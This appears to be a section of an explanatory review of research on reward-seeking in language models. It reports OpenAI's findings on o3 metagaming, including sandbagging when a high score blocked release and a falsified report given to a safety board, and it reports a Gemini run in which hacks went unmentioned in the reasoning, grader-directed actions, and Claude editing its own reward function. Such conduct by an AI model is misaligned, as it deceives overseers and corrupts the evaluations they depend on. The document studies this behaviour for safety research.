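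But Davidson also required a desire, and the experiment changes only beliefs. It can't show whether the model values the grader's approval, wants something that approval would bring, or treats the grader as the best guide to what it is supposed to do. The documents state that the leadership wants the opposite, which rules out the grader as a guide to the leadership's wishes. The model could still treat the grader as a guide to authorities the documents never mention, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave.

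### Reasoning about how one is graded

Researchers can also read what models write before they act. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines such reasoning in checkpoints from the same part of o3's training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a character's actions using knowledge the character does not have. Here it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. For example, a model pretending to be a company's assistant might wonder whether hidden tests will catch a trick.

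Metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking. A model could work out what a grader wants and then ignore it.

During this part of o3's training, metagaming became more common both in tests of ability and in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A narrower kind, in which the model remarks that somebody may be testing its alignment, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent of answers in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the ability tests. It rose even though this part of training included no tasks about alignment. Metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise.

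In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Over training, the model reasoned more about being in a test. This increase did not occur when they told it that scoring below the threshold would prevent its release.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) nevertheless found the model's reasoning hard to interpret. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and could refer to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage. It also used odd terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing it. A reader could take the same passage as evidence that the model thought it was in training, thought it was in a test, or drew no such distinction. Altering the model's activations along a direction meant to separate testing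 from ordinary use had mixed effects on its behaviour. The researchers took this as support for the view that the distinction was not the right one for this model.

More metagaming did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Its reasoning did not clearly show why it misbehaved.

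Changes after this stage are just as hard to interpret. In the test with the falsified report, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of answers at the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. In the test that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming instead rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

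### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a model's written reasoning became a worse guide to what it did. In this run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well as the answers. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

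If the total number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and unmentioned hacks grew from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the terms in the reasoning would have thought hacking was becoming much rarer. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, those terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

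The result shows that a fall in openly discussed hacking, or in metagaming, is weak evidence that the behaviour itself has gone away. It doesn't show that the model had decided to hide anything from a grader. If hacks the model mentioned earned less reward than hacks it didn't mention, reinforcement would have made unmentioned hacks more common even in a model that represented nothing about grading.

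Other evidence suggests that written reasoning is incomplete. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but chose actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on its models' activations, in which a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

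### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training would produce reward-seeking. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the probability of the first kind, the expected reward is

J = pS + (1 − p)L.

S, which the essay calls the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward of attempts that involve such reasoning. L, the local skill, is the average reward of the other attempts. One of these other attempts might use a habit that works well for one type of programming problem and has nothing to do with graders.

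Training can change p, S and L. As with the two-action learner, it raises the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, S − L. Each skill also improves with practice, and the model gets more practice at the kind of attempt it makes more often. If we describe each skill by its log-odds too, and all three quantities are equally easy to change, the average push on local skill is (1 − p)L(1 − L).

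Suppose reasoning about reward helps at first, with S at 0.6 and L at 0.4, but the model does it in only 1 percent of attempts. The push on reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The push on local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 120 times as strong. Local skill therefore catches up long before reward-seeking becomes common, and the advantage of reasoning about reward disappears.

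The outcome may differ when a model trains on many kinds of task. A habit of asking what the grader wants could be useful in all of them, so practice on one task would strengthen it in the others. A trick for sorting lists may not help with anything else. The two pushes in the example would be equal with 120 types of task in the extreme case, where reward-seeking transfers fully between tasks and local skill doesn't transfer at all. Reward-seeking would then have a much better chance of becoming common before local skills caught up.

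*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, this number rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The pattern also appears when the environments differ from one another, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

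More varied training levels made agents in CoinRun much more likely to pursue the coin instead of running to the right. If this account is correct, variety could also have the unwanted effect of producing agents that pursue reward itself, because such an agent gets every coin that a coin-seeker gets.

The model depends on several assumptions that its author considers unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at the task itself does nothing to improve S. In reality, a trained model that correctly guesses that a grader will check whether a list is in order still has to put it in order. The essay suggests that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. But a commenter argues that reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it merely relies on local skills, which training could improve directly. The commenter also notes that arithmetic is useful in many tasks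 and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety may therefore favour general skills of all kinds.

Nobody had tested these predictions on language models when the essay appeared. The essay proposes taking models in which researchers have deliberately made reward-seeking more common, training them first on single tasks and then on mixtures of different sizes, and measuring how well each skill transfers. The o3 results are compatible with these predictions, since the grader gap grew during training. But Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so their results can't show whether variety caused that growth.

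### Does reward hacking show that models want reward?

Turner argues that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. One is finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its stored value. Turner was replying to people who took the spread of reward hacking as proof against the 2022 essay in which Turner doubted that trained agents would aim primarily at reward. Turner thinks nearly all the known cases are of the first kind, which the essay was not about. Anthropic tested whether Claude would alter its own reward function after training that gradually encouraged such behaviour, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

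Turner adds that a model's references to reward in its reasoning do not establish whether it aims at reward itself. "To get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well", or an imitation of how people write about AI. It may also express a wish for reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. OpenAI's researchers found something similar when they tried to interpret metagaming.

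Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. His earlier view relied partly on the idea that an agent would acquire its main goals before it knew anything about reward. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any thoughts they already have about it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first.

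The reply is correct that reward hacking doesn't prove a model seeks reward, since a model can learn to edit test files without representing a grader. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues are better evidence because they measure whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour. Those beliefs had more influence in the two models that Redwood had trained to hack than in the original models, so learning to hack may encourage reward-seeking.

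How far this counts against Turner's prediction depends on what "reward" means. In the test with the promise, the late o3 checkpoint came close to being a reward optimiser as *Reward is not the optimization target* defines the term. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time, even though it needed the forbidden tool to finish the task. A commitment to honesty can't explain this, because it broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

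However, Turner's more recent prediction sets a higher standard. It would fail only if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that made such choices more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. The o3 checkpoint did what it expected the grader to approve of, in a small number of tests and after reading invented documents. The researchers did not measure whether it would change the grader or overwrite a score. A model could care about a grader's verdict but have no interest in the number that records it. Mallen's honest tests would address this more directly by offering a model control of the number, but only if the model believed the offer.
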